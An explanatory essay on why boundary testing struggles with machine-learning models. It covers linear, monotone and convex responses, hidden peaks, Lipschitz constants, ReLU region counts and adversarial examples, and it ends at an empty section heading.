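# Why non-linear behaviour makes edge-case test inputs for machine-learning systems hard to choose

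## What is boundary testing, and what does it assume about the system?

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing its output with the expected output. Almost every program has too many possible inputs to try them all, so testers choose a small number to represent the rest. In boundary testing, also called boundary value analysis, they choose inputs at the points in the input range where the program's behaviour should change. Hiroshima University's *How many test cases are enough?* lists the technique among the most widely used in practice. It relies on assumptions about the system that hold for much ordinary software but partly fail for systems that learn their behaviour from examples.

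### An age rule

Suppose a website accepts only customers aged 18 to 65. The rule divides the possible ages into three classes: 0 to 17 (too young), 18 to 65 (accepted) and 66 upwards (too old). Testers call this division equivalence partitioning, because the program should treat all the members of a class alike. If it does, one test per class is enough, such as ages 10, 40 and 80. Hierons explains in *Avoiding Coincidental Correctness in Boundary Value Analysis* that a program that applies the wrong calculation to a class will probably fail on most of its members, so almost any member will expose the mistake.

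But the programmer may treat each class correctly and still start or end one in the wrong place. Hierons calls this a domain fault. A program that wrongly accepts 17-year-olds can still give the right answer for ages 10, 40 and 80. Boundary value analysis looks for such faults by testing the values just on either side of each boundary, here 17, 18, 65 and 66.

| Test | Correct result | A coding slip that it catches |
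|---|---|---|
| 17 | refused | "age ≥ 17" in place of "age ≥ 18" |
| 18 | accepted | "age > 18" in place of "age ≥ 18" |
| 65 | accepted | "age < 65" in place of "age ≤ 65" |
| 66 | refused | "age ≤ 66" in place of "age ≤ 65" |

Some mistakes get past all four. *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus* (Hamburg and Roman, 2025) explains the method as taught by ISTQB, an international body that certifies software testers. It uses the example of a login name that must have at least 6 characters. A programmer can write the check for names that are too short as "length ≤ 5" or "length < 6". Replacing the comparison sign in each version with every possible wrong one gives ten faulty programs, and testing lengths 5 and 6 exposes eight of them. The other two, "length = 5" and "length ≠ 6", give the right answer at both test points but wrong answers further out.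 Adding lengths 4 and 7 catches both. An age rule that refused only people aged exactly 17, and let in 16-year-olds, would go undetected in the same way.

The University of Melbourne's course notes, *Boundary-Value Analysis*, attribute mistakes at the borders to the conditions in a program's if-statements and loops. Programmers are sometimes unsure where the border should be, or they write the condition wrongly. There is some evidence that boundary testing works. According to *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (2020), early results cast doubt on whether the method beat random testing, but later ones favoured it. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (2022) describes one of the favourable results, in which Reid found that boundary tests detected faults in a real software project more effectively than either equivalence partitioning or random inputs. Reid's result comes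 from a single project, which was an ordinary program and not a machine-learning system.

### Several inputs at once

Suppose the website also asks for a loan amount, from 1,000 to 50,000 euros. Neate's *Boundary Value Analysis*, following a textbook by Paul Jorgensen, describes the usual way to extend the method to more than one input. Each input gets five values: its minimum, a value just above that, a middle value, one just below the maximum, and the maximum. The tester holds one input at its middle value and tries all five values of the other, then does the reverse. This pairs the ages 18, 19, 40, 64 and 65 with a loan of 25,000, and the amounts 1,000, 1,001, 25,000, 49,999 and 50,000 with an age of 40. Both lists include the pair (40, 25,000), so there are nine different tests. For n inputs, there are 4n + 1.

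The scheme varies one input at a time because it assumes that failures seldom come from two faults acting together, which reliability engineers call the single-fault assumption. A tester who doubts this can test every combination of the five values for each input, which takes 25 tests for two inputs and 5ⁿ for n. With ten inputs, this requires 9,765,625 tests, compared with 41 when varying one input at a time.

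The input space is the set of all inputs the system can be given. It has one dimension for each input variable, so with two variables it can be drawn as a rectangle. A corner is an input at which every variable is at one end of its allowed range, such as an 18-year-old customer who wants 1,000 euros. The nine tests form a cross through the middle of the rectangle and include none of its four corners, while the 25 tests include all four.

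Even the larger scheme can miss important cases. One of Neate's examples is a program that takes a date and returns the next one. The five test values for the day are 1, 2, 15, 30 and 31, and combining them with five months and five years gives 125 tests. These include 30 February, which does not exist, but omit 28 and 29 February, where the rule is most complicated. The last valid day depends on the month and year, but the scheme treats the three inputs as independent, so it cannot account for this. Neate therefore restricts the method to independent variables that represent bounded physical quantities. According to lecture slides from York University, it also works poorly for yes-or-no inputs and for inputs such as PINs, whose numerical order has no meaning.

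### Domain testing

In 1980, Lee White and Edward Cohen introduced domain testing, a more general method that handles borders that depend on several inputs together. It is useful here because they wrote down their assumptions. *Theoretical Foundations of Software Technology* (Chandrasekaran, White and Buttelmann, 1983) reprints a paper in which White, Cohen and Steven Zeil explain the method.

All the inputs that take the same route through a program's if-statements form a domain, and each condition along the route defines part of the domain's border. A border is linear if it can be written as a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ = K, where the x's are the inputs and the a's and K are constants (Tian, 2007, *Software Quality Engineering*). With two inputs, this is a straight line.

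Suppose a lender allows monthly repayments of up to 30% of monthly income. The tester reads the border in the program's code, places two test points far apart on it (the ON points), and places a third just off it, between the other two (the OFF point). If the programmer typed 35% by mistake, the ON points at incomes of 1,000 and 5,000 are repayments of 350 and 1,750. The program accepts both but the lender's rule forbids them, which reveals the mistake. If the programmer typed 25%, the program handles the ON points correctly but refuses the OFF point, a repayment of 750.01 on an income of 3,000, which the rule allows. The program's border can also cross the correct one. If the code says 25% of income plus 200, the ON point at an income of 1,000 reveals the mistake, because the program accepts 450 where the limit is 300. The program handles the other two points correctly.

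Two points fix a straight line, so if all three answers are right, the program's border can differ from the correct one by at most ε, the distance the tester chose for the OFF point. With N inputs, fixing a border takes N points, so the method needs N ON points and one OFF point per border, or N + 3 points where the condition is an equality. Ten inputs therefore need 11 or 13 tests per border, far fewer than 5ⁿ, and the method is proven to detect any border error larger than ε.

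The proof needs six assumptions:

1. A wrong route through the program never happens to produce the right output.
2. The programmer has not left out a condition altogether.
3. Each border comes from a single, simple condition.
4. Neighbouring domains compute different things.
5. The border in the program is linear and, if it is wrong, the correct border is linear too.
6. The inputs vary continuously, so that the OFF point can be as close to the border as the tester likes.

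White and his co-authors regard the first two assumptions as limits on any testing. The fifth keeps the number of tests small. They say that the method still applies to curved borders, but that the number of tests "may become inordinate" and that borders in higher dimensions bring complex problems. Three points determine a circle, but a border that may take any shape can pass through every ON point and bulge in between, so no finite number of points can determine it. Even with straight borders, a program may contain an enormous number of routes, and White concedes in a companion paper in the same volume that testing them all this way would take too much work for any practical program.

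### What a passed test is worth

A tester can draw conclusions about untried inputs from boundary tests only with further knowledge, including where the borders are. *Automated Support for Unit Test Generation* (Fontes, Gay and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a body-mass calculator that divides weight by the square of height and compares the result with 18.5, 25, 30 and 40. On a graph of weight against height, these borders are curves, but the tester can locate them easily because the formula is in the code. The class changes from normal weight to overweight at 64 kilograms for a woman 1.60 metres tall and at 81 kilograms for a woman 1.80 metres tall, so the tester can put a test on either side of each border.

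Boundary testing also requires the tester to infer what happens between the tests. If the website accepts 18 and 65, the tester concludes that it will accept 40, which is safe provided the program contains no other condition on age. Hamburg and Roman therefore allow the method only where everything between two members of a class also belongs to that class. *Smoke Testing for Machine Learning* (2020) applies the same idea to a loop, which should work for any number of repetitions up to the maximum if it works for none, one and the maximum. United States defence guidance likewise acknowledges that testing relies on interpolation, which means inferring how a system behaves at untested points from the tested points on either side. The tester also needs a way to define "between". Hierons observes that boundary testing requires at least an ordering of the inputs, and ideally a measure of distance.

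Boundary testing also needs a test oracle, which tells the tester the correct output for a given input. For the age rule, the oracle is the rule itself. White notes that in practice the programmer or user has to act as the oracle, and that the time this takes is a major part of the cost of software. An oracle that checks only outputs can also miss a fault. Hierons imagines a utility that bills for water and electricity and takes 20% off the electricity once a customer has bought b units of water. Suppose a tester tries a customer who bought exactly b units of water and no electricity. This input is on the border, but with no electricity to discount, the bill is correct however far the programmer has misplaced the border.

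### When nobody wrote the rule

Suppose instead that the lender has no rule, only records of past loans showing each borrower's age, income and loan amount, and whether the borrower repaid. A training algorithm adjusts the many numbers in a formula until the formula's outputs match the records as closely as it can get them. The resulting formula is a trained model, and the output it gives for an input is its response. This model is a classifier because its response is a label from a fixed list, "will repay" or "will default".

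A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs where it switches from one label to the other. It corresponds to the borders in the age rule, but no line of the model contains "18" or "30% of income". *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing* (2021) gives this as the reason domain testing is hard to apply to such classifiers, because testers usually have neither the correct border nor the model's actual one. The paper compares a hand-coded classifier, whose border is available, with several models trained on 5,000 random points from it. The models' borders were wrong in highly complicated ways, unlike the shifts and tilts that domain testing looks for.

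How predictably a model behaves between test points depends on how its output changes with its inputs. Many classifiers compute a numerical score and then choose a label from it. The score is linear if each unit of change in an input changes it by a fixed amount, whatever the values of the other inputs. It is monotone if it only ever rises, or only ever falls, as a given input rises. A score that rises with income, steeply at first and then hardly at all, is monotone but not linear. A score that rises with age until 50 and then falls is neither. The age rule is also neither, since its decision goes from refusal to acceptance and back to refusal as age increases, but a tester can still manage because the two ages at which the decision changes are written down.

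All this matters most for neural networks, and the ReLU network is the simplest kind to reason about. It consists of many small units, each of which multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. For example, a unit that takes an age and subtracts 30 outputs 0 up to age 30 and then rises by one for each additional year, so its graph is two straight lines that meet at 30. Later units combine the outputs of earlier ones in the same way, so the function the whole network computes is also made of linear pieces, sometimes a vast number of them.

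One could therefore write a ReLU network as an ordinary program, with an if-statement for each unit, and every border between its pieces would be straight, as White and Cohen require. This would not help the tester much. A hundred units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of "negative" and "not negative", or about 10³⁰ paths through the program, though many of them may be impossible. There is also no specification of where any of the bends should be.

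### Corners and edge cases

Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) distinguish corner cases from edge cases in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, though people often use the terms interchangeably. They define a corner case as a combination of normal operating conditions, such as an icy road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. Designers should expect each of these conditions, and only the combination may be rare. An edge case is a rare situation that needs specific design attention. A corner case is also an edge case only if the combination is both infrequent and new in its effect on the system. They mention that "edge case" traditionally referred to a type of boundary condition, which is closer to how someone testing the age rule would use it.

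For trained models, a broader definition of an edge case is more useful. It is an input at which the system's behaviour changes sharply, reaches a limit or fails. Such an input need not lie at a corner or at the end of any range. Koopman and his co-authors give the example of a light haze that is unremarkable to a human driver but makes a vehicle's perception fail.

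## Where do the extremes of a model's response lie when it is not linear?

To find a model's limits, a tester looks for the highest and lowest responses it gives to any allowed input. These extremes also show whether a classifier can ever give a particular label. If the lender's model refuses applicants who score below 50, it refuses at least one allowed applicant exactly when its lowest score in the allowed range is below 50. The number of tests needed to find the extremes depends on the shape of the function the model computes.

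When each input has its own range and the model accepts any combination of values within those ranges, mathematicians call the input space a box, however many inputs there are.

### Linear and monotone responses

A linear response to n inputs has the form

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where b is a constant and each weight w is the amount by which the response changes when that input rises by one unit. The formula contains n + 1 unknown numbers, so n + 1 well-chosen tests are enough to work them all out. The tester picks a starting point and then changes one input at a time, and each change reveals one weight.

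Suppose the lender's score depends on age, from 18 to 65, and loan amount, from 1,000 to 50,000 euros. An 18-year-old who asks for 1,000 scores 48. A 19-year-old who asks for the same amount scores 48.5, and an 18-year-old who asks for 2,000 scores 47. If the score is linear, it must be 40 + 0.5 × age − 0.001 × loan. This score rises with age and falls with loan amount, so the tester can work out both extremes without testing the applicants who get them. The highest score, 71.5, goes to a 65-year-old who asks for 1,000, and the lowest, −1, goes to an 18-year-old who asks for 50,000.

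In general, if input i runs from lᵢ to uᵢ, the maximum is

b + max(w₁l₁, w₁u₁) + … + max(wₙlₙ, wₙuₙ).

A linear model's maximum lies at the corner where every input with a positive weight is at the top of its range and every input with a negative weight is at the bottom. The minimum lies at the opposite corner. A linear model with 100 inputs needs 101 tests, although its input space has about 10³⁰ corners.

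These tests cannot show that the response is linear. Countless curved functions also give 48, 48.5 and 47 at the three test points, and no number of further tests would rule them all out. The tester has to learn from another source, such as the developer, that the model is linear.

The extremes of a monotone response are nearly as easy to find as those of a linear one. Suppose the score always rises with age and always falls with the size of the loan, whatever the value of the other input. Raising any applicant's age to 65 and cutting the loan to 1,000 cannot lower the score, so nobody scores higher than a 65-year-old who borrows 1,000. By the same reasoning, the youngest applicant with the largest loan gets the lowest score. Two tests at opposite corners of the input range therefore find both extremes, however many inputs there are, provided that the tester knows whether each input raises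 or lowers the response.

Monotonicity also lets the tester apply one result to many other inputs. If a 30-year-old who wants 10,000 euros scores 60, then everyone older who wants less scores at least 60. The score may still jump anywhere between the two corners, so testing only those corners does not locate the decision boundary. A developer can build a model to be monotone, but ordinary training does not ensure it.

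### Interactions between inputs

Two inputs interact if the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. Consider this response to two inputs that each run from 0 to 1:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

When x₂ is 0, the response equals x₁, so it rises with x₁. When x₂ is 1, the response equals 1 − x₁, so it falls as x₁ rises. When x₂ is 0.5, the x₁ terms cancel and the response is 0.5 whatever the value of x₁. By symmetry, the response is also 0.5 for every value of x₂ when x₁ is 0.5.

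The usual scheme of varying one input at a time while holding the other at its middle value fails here. All nine tests return exactly 0.5, so the tester would wrongly conclude that neither input matters. The response is 1 at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) and 0 at the other two. The 25-test scheme includes the corners, so it finds both extremes.

A lender's model could easily learn that a large loan is a good sign in applicants with high incomes and a bad sign in those with low incomes. At a middle income the two effects may cancel, so a tester who varies the loan size only at that income would see no change in the model's output.

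Trying every combination of two inputs at a time can also miss the extremes, because three or more inputs can interact. The function 0.5 + 0.5(2x₁ − 1)(2x₂ − 1)(2x₃ − 1) returns 0.5 whenever any input is 0.5. A tester who varies any two inputs and leaves the third at 0.5 therefore sees no change, although the response is 0 or 1 at every corner. The same construction works for any number of inputs, and the response changes only when a test moves all of them away from 0.5.

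Without interactions, the response is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, so the tester can find the best value of each input separately and combine them. Five values per input may still not be enough, because any of these functions may have a peak between the tested values.

### Convex responses

A function is convex if a straight line drawn between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. With one input, the graph is shaped like a valley or, in the simplest case, is a straight line. An example with two inputs is (x₁ − 0.4)² + (x₂ − 0.7)². On the unit square, where both inputs run from 0 to 1, its minimum is 0 at the interior point (0.4, 0.7), and its maximum is 0.85 at the corner (1, 0).

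A convex function over a box always reaches its maximum at a corner. Every point in the box is a weighted average of the corners, and convexity means that the response at that point is at most the same weighted average of the corner responses. That average cannot exceed the largest corner response, so no point in the box can have a higher response than every corner.

To use this fact, the tester may have to try all the corners. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ corners, or 4 for two inputs, 1,024 for ten and more than a billion for thirty. In the example above, the tester can choose the better end of each range separately because the two inputs do not interact. This does not work for inputs that interact. The function (x₁ − x₂)², for example, equals x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + x₂², and because of the middle term the best value of x₁ is 1 if x₂ is 0 but 0 if x₂ is 1. With hundreds of inputs and a term like this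 for every pair, the best value of each input depends on all the others.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, start a proof from a problem of this kind, which is to maximise a sum of squares, (h₁·σ)² + (h₂·σ)² + …, where each h·σ is a weighted sum of variables that range from 0 to 1. The problem is NP-hard. No known method solves any NP-hard problem reasonably fast in every large case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The problem is this hard even though the solver knows the whole formula, whereas a tester may see only the model's responses.

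The minimum of a convex function is much easier to find. It may lie inside the box, where boundary tests would miss it, but any local minimum is also the global minimum, so a search that keeps moving downhill will approach the lowest point.

### A peak between the tests

A function that is neither linear, monotone nor convex can have its extremes anywhere. The following response is defined on the unit square:

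f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 1 − 10|x₁ − 0.37| − 10|x₂ − 0.62|)

A model's response can be 1 at the point (0.37, 0.62), fall steeply to 0 on all sides and stay 0 everywhere else. A small ReLU network can compute this response exactly. The distance |x₁ − 0.37| is the sum of max(0, x₁ − 0.37) and max(0, 0.37 − x₁), which takes two units. Two more do the same for x₂, and a fifth unit combines the four results.

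A boundary tester would try 0, 0.01, 0.5, 0.99 and 1 for each input. Of the 25 combinations, (0.5, 0.5) is the closest to the peak, but the sum inside the brackets there is 1 − 1.3 − 1.2 = −1.5, so the response is 0. The model also returns 0 for the other 24 combinations, and therefore for the nine tests that vary one input at a time, which are among the 25. The tester could reasonably conclude that the model always returns 0, although anyone able to read the formula would see that the response can reach 1.

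The response is above 0 only inside a diamond that reaches 0.1 from the peak along each axis. Its area is 2 × 0.1² = 0.02, or 2% of the square. Random tests would do better here than boundary tests. Each random test has a 2% chance of landing in the diamond, so it takes 50 on average to hit it, and 25 have about a 40% chance of hitting it at least once.

Random testing loses this advantage as the number of inputs grows. The same construction in ten dimensions has ten terms of the form 10|xᵢ − cᵢ|, with each cᵢ between 0.1 and 0.9. The response is above 0 in only 0.2¹⁰/10!, or about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴, of the cube's volume. Random tests would need about 3.5 × 10¹³ tries on average to hit this region once. At a million tests a second, that would take more than a year, and the response at that point would probably be barely above 0.

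Part of this figure comes from the shape of the peak. Each extra input that is slightly off centre lowers the response further, so the peak is narrow in most directions. If the response depended only on the input furthest off centre, the non-zero region would be a cube that fills 0.2¹⁰ of the space, or about one ten-millionth. Ten million tests are feasible for a fast model, but twenty inputs would require about 10¹⁴.

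### What a limit on steepness buys

Tests can miss the peak because it is narrow, and a peak of height 1 can only be narrow if its sides are steep. A tester who knows the function's maximum steepness can work out how narrow such a peak can be and space the tests closely enough to detect it.

The Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in input. Its value depends on how one measures a change in several inputs at once. For a grid of tests, the convenient measure is the largest change in any single input.

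Suppose two inputs run from 0 to 1, L is 10, and the tester wants to know the maximum to within 0.1. A square grid of 50 × 50 = 2,500 tests can place each input's test values at 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, up to 0.99. Every point in the square is then within 0.01 of some test in both inputs, so its response differs from that test's result by at most 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. The true maximum is therefore no more than 0.1 above the highest result.

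For n inputs and a tolerance of e, the number of tests needed is (L/2e)ⁿ. With ten inputs and the same L and e, that is 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷ tests, which would take some 3,000 years at a million tests a second.

Benning (2025) presents this counting argument in *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* and concludes that guaranteed global optimisation in high dimensions is hopeless without stronger assumptions. Choosing the test points more cleverly does not help in the worst case. If the square is divided into 2,500 equal cells and there are fewer than 2,500 tests, at least one cell contains no test, and a function with L = 10 can rise to 0.1 in the middle of that cell and be 0 everywhere outside it.

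This method can find the hidden peak in two dimensions. Moving both inputs 0.01 closer to the peak raises the response by 0.2, so L is 20. Even a coarse 10-by-10 grid of tests finds the peak, because the test at (0.35, 0.65) returns 0.5. The boundary tests missed the peak because they are concentrated near the edges and centre lines, with large gaps in between.

A tester can also use L to skip some inputs as results come in, but this helps less as the number of input variables increases. If a test returns a low value, nearby inputs cannot hold the maximum. However, each low result rules out only a small neighbourhood, which is a vanishing share of a space with many dimensions. *LIPO+* (Serré, Beja-Battais and colleagues, 2024) proves that a family of such methods quickly turns into purely random search as the number of input variables increases.

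All these numbers describe the worst function that satisfies the limit on steepness. Benning points out that an adversary chooses this function to return zero value and zero slope wherever the search looks, and that a random function is unlikely to do this. Slopes usually help guide a search, which helps to explain why training, itself a search over millions of numbers, works in practice. This makes the worst case less likely in any particular model, but a tester who has to guarantee a limit cannot rule it out on those grounds.

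### How steep is the model?

The grid method requires L or a known upper bound on it. In a ReLU network, the response is linear on each piece, so L is the slope of the steepest piece. Finding it means searching over all the pieces, and Scaman and Virmaux proved that calculating L exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks. Their proof converts the problem of maximising a convex sum of squares into finding the steepest slope of such a network, so a fast method for finding the slope would also solve the maximisation problem.

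It is easy to compute an upper bound on L, the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs. Each layer has its own maximum stretch, and multiplying these factors gives the bound. If each of ten layers can at most double a distance, L is at most 1,024. The true value may be far smaller, because the calculation assumes that every layer stretches most in exactly the direction in which the previous layer did, and that no unit outputs zero.

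Scaman and Virmaux measured the gap in small networks with two inputs, where they could search for the steepest slope on a fine grid. They trained networks with 20 units per layer on 15,000 points from a smooth random function. They call the layer-by-layer product AutoLip, and SeqLip refines it by considering neighbouring layers together. Both use ordinary straight-line distance.

| Layers | Steepest slope at the data points | Steepest slope on the grid | SeqLip upper bound | AutoLip upper bound |
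|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.36 | 6.56 | 21.47 | 33.04 |
| 5 | 6.77 | 7.1 | 72.87 | 134.4 |
| 7 | 5.4 | 6.51 | 130.2 | 294.6 |
| 10 | 10.04 | 17.1 | 2,463 | 19,248 |

For the ten-layer network, the AutoLip bound is over 1,100 times the steepest slope on the grid. With two inputs, the number of tests grows with the square of L, so a tester using this bound would run about 1.3 million times as many tests as one using the grid slope. For AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, AutoLip gave a bound of 3.62 × 10⁷ and the refined method gave 5.45 × 10⁶. Scaman and Virmaux think the AutoLip figure is probably well above the true value.

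The alternative is to measure the slope at many inputs and take the steepest. This gives only a lower bound, because an untested piece may be steeper. In the ten-layer network, the steepest slope found at 15,000 data points was 10.04, although the grid contained a slope of 17.1. Simulated annealing, a search method that accepts some downhill moves to avoid getting stuck, found only 5.77. If a tester used 10.04 as L, the grid of tests would be too coarse and its guarantee would be false.

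The hidden peak is an extreme example of the same problem. The response and its slope are both 0 at all 25 boundary tests, so a tester who estimated L from those tests would get 0. A function with L = 0 is constant, so by the formula, no further tests would be needed, even though the 25 tests had missed the peak.

*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that, under standard assumptions, no efficient deterministic method can guarantee even a close estimate of the local Lipschitz constant for every ReLU network. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes an exact method, LipMIP, that treats the search over pieces as an integer programming problem. Its answers are certain, but the hardness results imply that it can take impractically long on large networks.

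Convexity does not make the steepness easy to compute either. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer that are convex by design. Finding the lowest response of these networks is easy, but deciding whether the Lipschitz constant reaches a given value is NP-complete when distance is measured in the ordinary way. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that the constant for convex ReLU networks can be computed in polynomial time if distance is instead the sum of the changes in the separate inputs. L is then the steepest slope along any single input, so combinations of inputs no longer matter.

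### How many linear pieces can a network have?

Someone who can read a ReLU network's weights can also find its maximum piece by piece. The response is linear on each piece, so its maximum there lies at one of the piece's corners, where bends in the function meet each other or the sides of the box. One could solve a linear program to find the highest point of each piece, then take the highest of these. The more pieces there are, the longer this takes.

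Each piece corresponds to one combination of units being on (passing a positive sum forward) or off, so N units allow at most 2ᴺ pieces. In a network with one hidden layer and two inputs, each unit bends the function along a straight line, so 96 units can divide the input plane into at most 4,657 pieces.

Arranging the same units in several layers allows many more pieces, because a layer can fold the input space. For example, suppose a function of one input rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 as x goes from 0.5 to 1. It maps both halves of the range onto the same interval, like a strip of paper folded in the middle. Whatever the next layer does to that interval therefore appears twice in the original range, once forwards and once in reverse. If the next layer folds again, there are four pieces, and each further fold doubles the number.

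Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, used folding to calculate how many pieces a network can have if its weights are suitable. With n inputs and k hidden layers of w units each, where w is at least n, the maximum is at least

⌊w/n⌋^(n(k − 1)) × [C(w, 0) + C(w, 1) + … + C(w, n)]

where ⌊w/n⌋ is w/n rounded down and C(w, j) is the number of ways to choose j units from w. For two inputs and three layers of 32 units, this gives 16⁴ × 529, or about 35 million pieces. That network has 96 units, the same number that could make only 4,657 pieces in a single layer.

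Folding could mislead a tester even when a model has only one input. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) describes a known construction that produces a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth from 3n + 4 units, so 64 units give more than a million teeth. Suppose the teeth evenly fill the input range from 0 to 1, and the output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 across each tooth. A tester who tries the 1,025 inputs 0, 1/1024, 2/1024 and so on up to 1 lands at the foot of a tooth every time and sees only zeros.

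Depth can therefore make testing difficult even when a network has only one input variable. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) uses folding to prove that the Lipschitz constant of a deep ReLU network of this kind is NP-hard to compute.

### How many pieces do trained networks have?

The sawtooth depends on exact weights. When Hanin and Rolnick added slight random noise to the weights, most of the teeth disappeared. They also proved that, in a network with random starting weights, the average number of pieces along a line is proportional to the number of units, however the units are arranged in layers. Each unit usually switches on or off only a few times along the line. A unit switches many times only if its input repeatedly crosses the switching point, which requires unusually large or well-coordinated weights.

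Training does not change the number of pieces much. Hanin and Rolnick trained networks to recognise handwritten digits from images of 784 pixels, and counted the pieces along lines through the input space. The count began close to the number of units and stayed near that value throughout training, with a slight dip early on. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) extends the theory to more inputs. When there are many more units than inputs, its estimate of the average number of pieces is about Nⁿ/n!, where N is the number of units and n the number of inputs. This is roughly what a single layer would produce. For two inputs and three layers of 32 units, the estimate is 96²/2, or 4,608, compared with the 35 million that suitable weights would allow.

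They then tried to raise the count by training this network on a task that rewards complexity, memorising random labels for random points in a plane. The count rose slightly with the amount to memorise, but never by more than a small factor before the task became too hard and training failed.

Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025) also found low counts, proving in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* that very wide networks with one input and random starting weights have, on average, about as many pieces as units. But Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2023), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, found a way to restrict the weights so that a network of depth d starts with exactly 2ᵈ pieces and keeps them during training. The low counts therefore result from how people usually train networks, and a different method could produce far more pieces.

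The low counts are for lines and planes, but a tester has to deal with the whole input space. For N = 96 units and n = 10 inputs, Nⁿ/n! gives about 1.8 × 10¹³ pieces. With 784 inputs there are more dimensions than units, so the formula for a single layer of 96 units gives 2⁹⁶ pieces, the most that 96 units can produce.

A piece can also be very small. In Hanin and Rolnick's experiments, the average distance from a random input to the nearest bend was between 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of units. For a network with 96 units, that is 0.004 to 0.016. A test that records both the response and the slope determines the function exactly on the piece containing the input, but often no further than this distance. However, crossing a bend may matter little. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites earlier findings that many neighbouring pieces in trained networks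 have similar slopes, so the number of pieces can overstate how non-linear a network is.

Listing the pieces is slow, but Froese and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no method is much faster in the worst case. They also showed that even approximating a ReLU network's maximum to within any fixed factor is NP-hard. It is not always possible to find out in advance how long the list will be. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that counting the pieces is intractable even for networks with one hidden layer.

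Having few pieces helps someone who can read the weights much more than someone who can only run tests. The five pieces of the hidden peak in two dimensions are four sloping triangles that meet at the top and the flat area around them. The version with ten inputs has 21 units and 1,025 pieces, which a computer could list from the weights almost instantly. A tester choosing inputs at random would still need about 3.5 × 10¹³ tries to discover that the response is not 0 everywhere.

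## Is non-linearity really what makes the edges hard to find?

The hardest models to test are non-linear, but they also tend to have thousands of inputs and no written specification. Either could make edge cases hard to find even if the model were linear. Non-linearity may also not be enough to make them hard to find, because an ordinary program's output can jump between neighbouring inputs and boundary testing still works on it.

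### Many small changes add up

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. An altered photograph may look identical to the original. Researchers initially attributed adversarial examples to the extreme non-linearity of neural networks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this as the generally accepted explanation.

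The argument starts with a linear score. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, three for each pixel. Suppose that each value runs from 0 to 1 and that each weight is 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative. Digital images usually store each value in 256 levels, so the smallest possible change is 1/255, which no viewer would notice. If every input with a positive weight goes up by 1/255 and every input with a negative weight goes down by 1/255, the score rises by

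150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

In general, the largest possible change in the score is ε × m × n, where ε is the size of each step, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The steps stay invisible however many inputs there are, but their combined effect on the score grows with n.

If a tester chose the direction of each step at random, the score would barely change. The positive and negative effects mostly cancel, and the remainder typically grows only with the square root of n. Here it is √150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 0.015. Even the largest of a million random changes would typically be only about 0.07. If the score has to move by 1 to change the label, random tests of this size will practically never change the label. But moving one input in six by a single level would be enough if each moved in the right direction.

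Boundary tests do no better if the model returns only a label. Suppose the score is 1 when every input is at its middle value, and the label changes at 0. Varying one input at a time takes 4n + 1 tests, which is 602,113 here. Each test changes the score by at most 0.005, so every test returns the same label. This kind of boundary testing can therefore fail on a linear model just because the model has many inputs.

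Goodfellow and his co-authors tested the idea on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They trained a logistic regression model, which converts a linear score into a probability, to tell 3s from 7s. It got 1.6% of the images wrong. When they changed the value of every pixel by 0.25, a quarter of the range, in the worst direction for the model, the error rate rose to 99%. The change was easy to see, but people could still read the digits because the images are almost purely black and white.

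For neural networks, "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used an approximation called the fast gradient sign method. It calculates how the model's error changes with each input, then moves every input by the same amount in the direction that increases the error. This treats the network as if it were linear around the original image. With the same step of 0.25, a maxout network, which like a ReLU network computes a function with many linear pieces, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. When this network and a linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. This agreement would be hard to explain if each model's errors were scattered in different places.

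Not every linear model is brittle. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) cites experiments in which linear classifiers did not suffer from adversarial examples as evidence against the linear explanation. The size of the weights matters. If the score is the average of all 150,528 inputs, each weight is 1/150,528, and changing every input by up to 1/255 changes the score by at most 1/255, or about 0.004. According to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a small change can flip a linear classifier's answer if the score is small compared with the length of its weight vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). The new answer is a mistake only if the correct answer has stayed the same.

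### Random changes and worst-case changes

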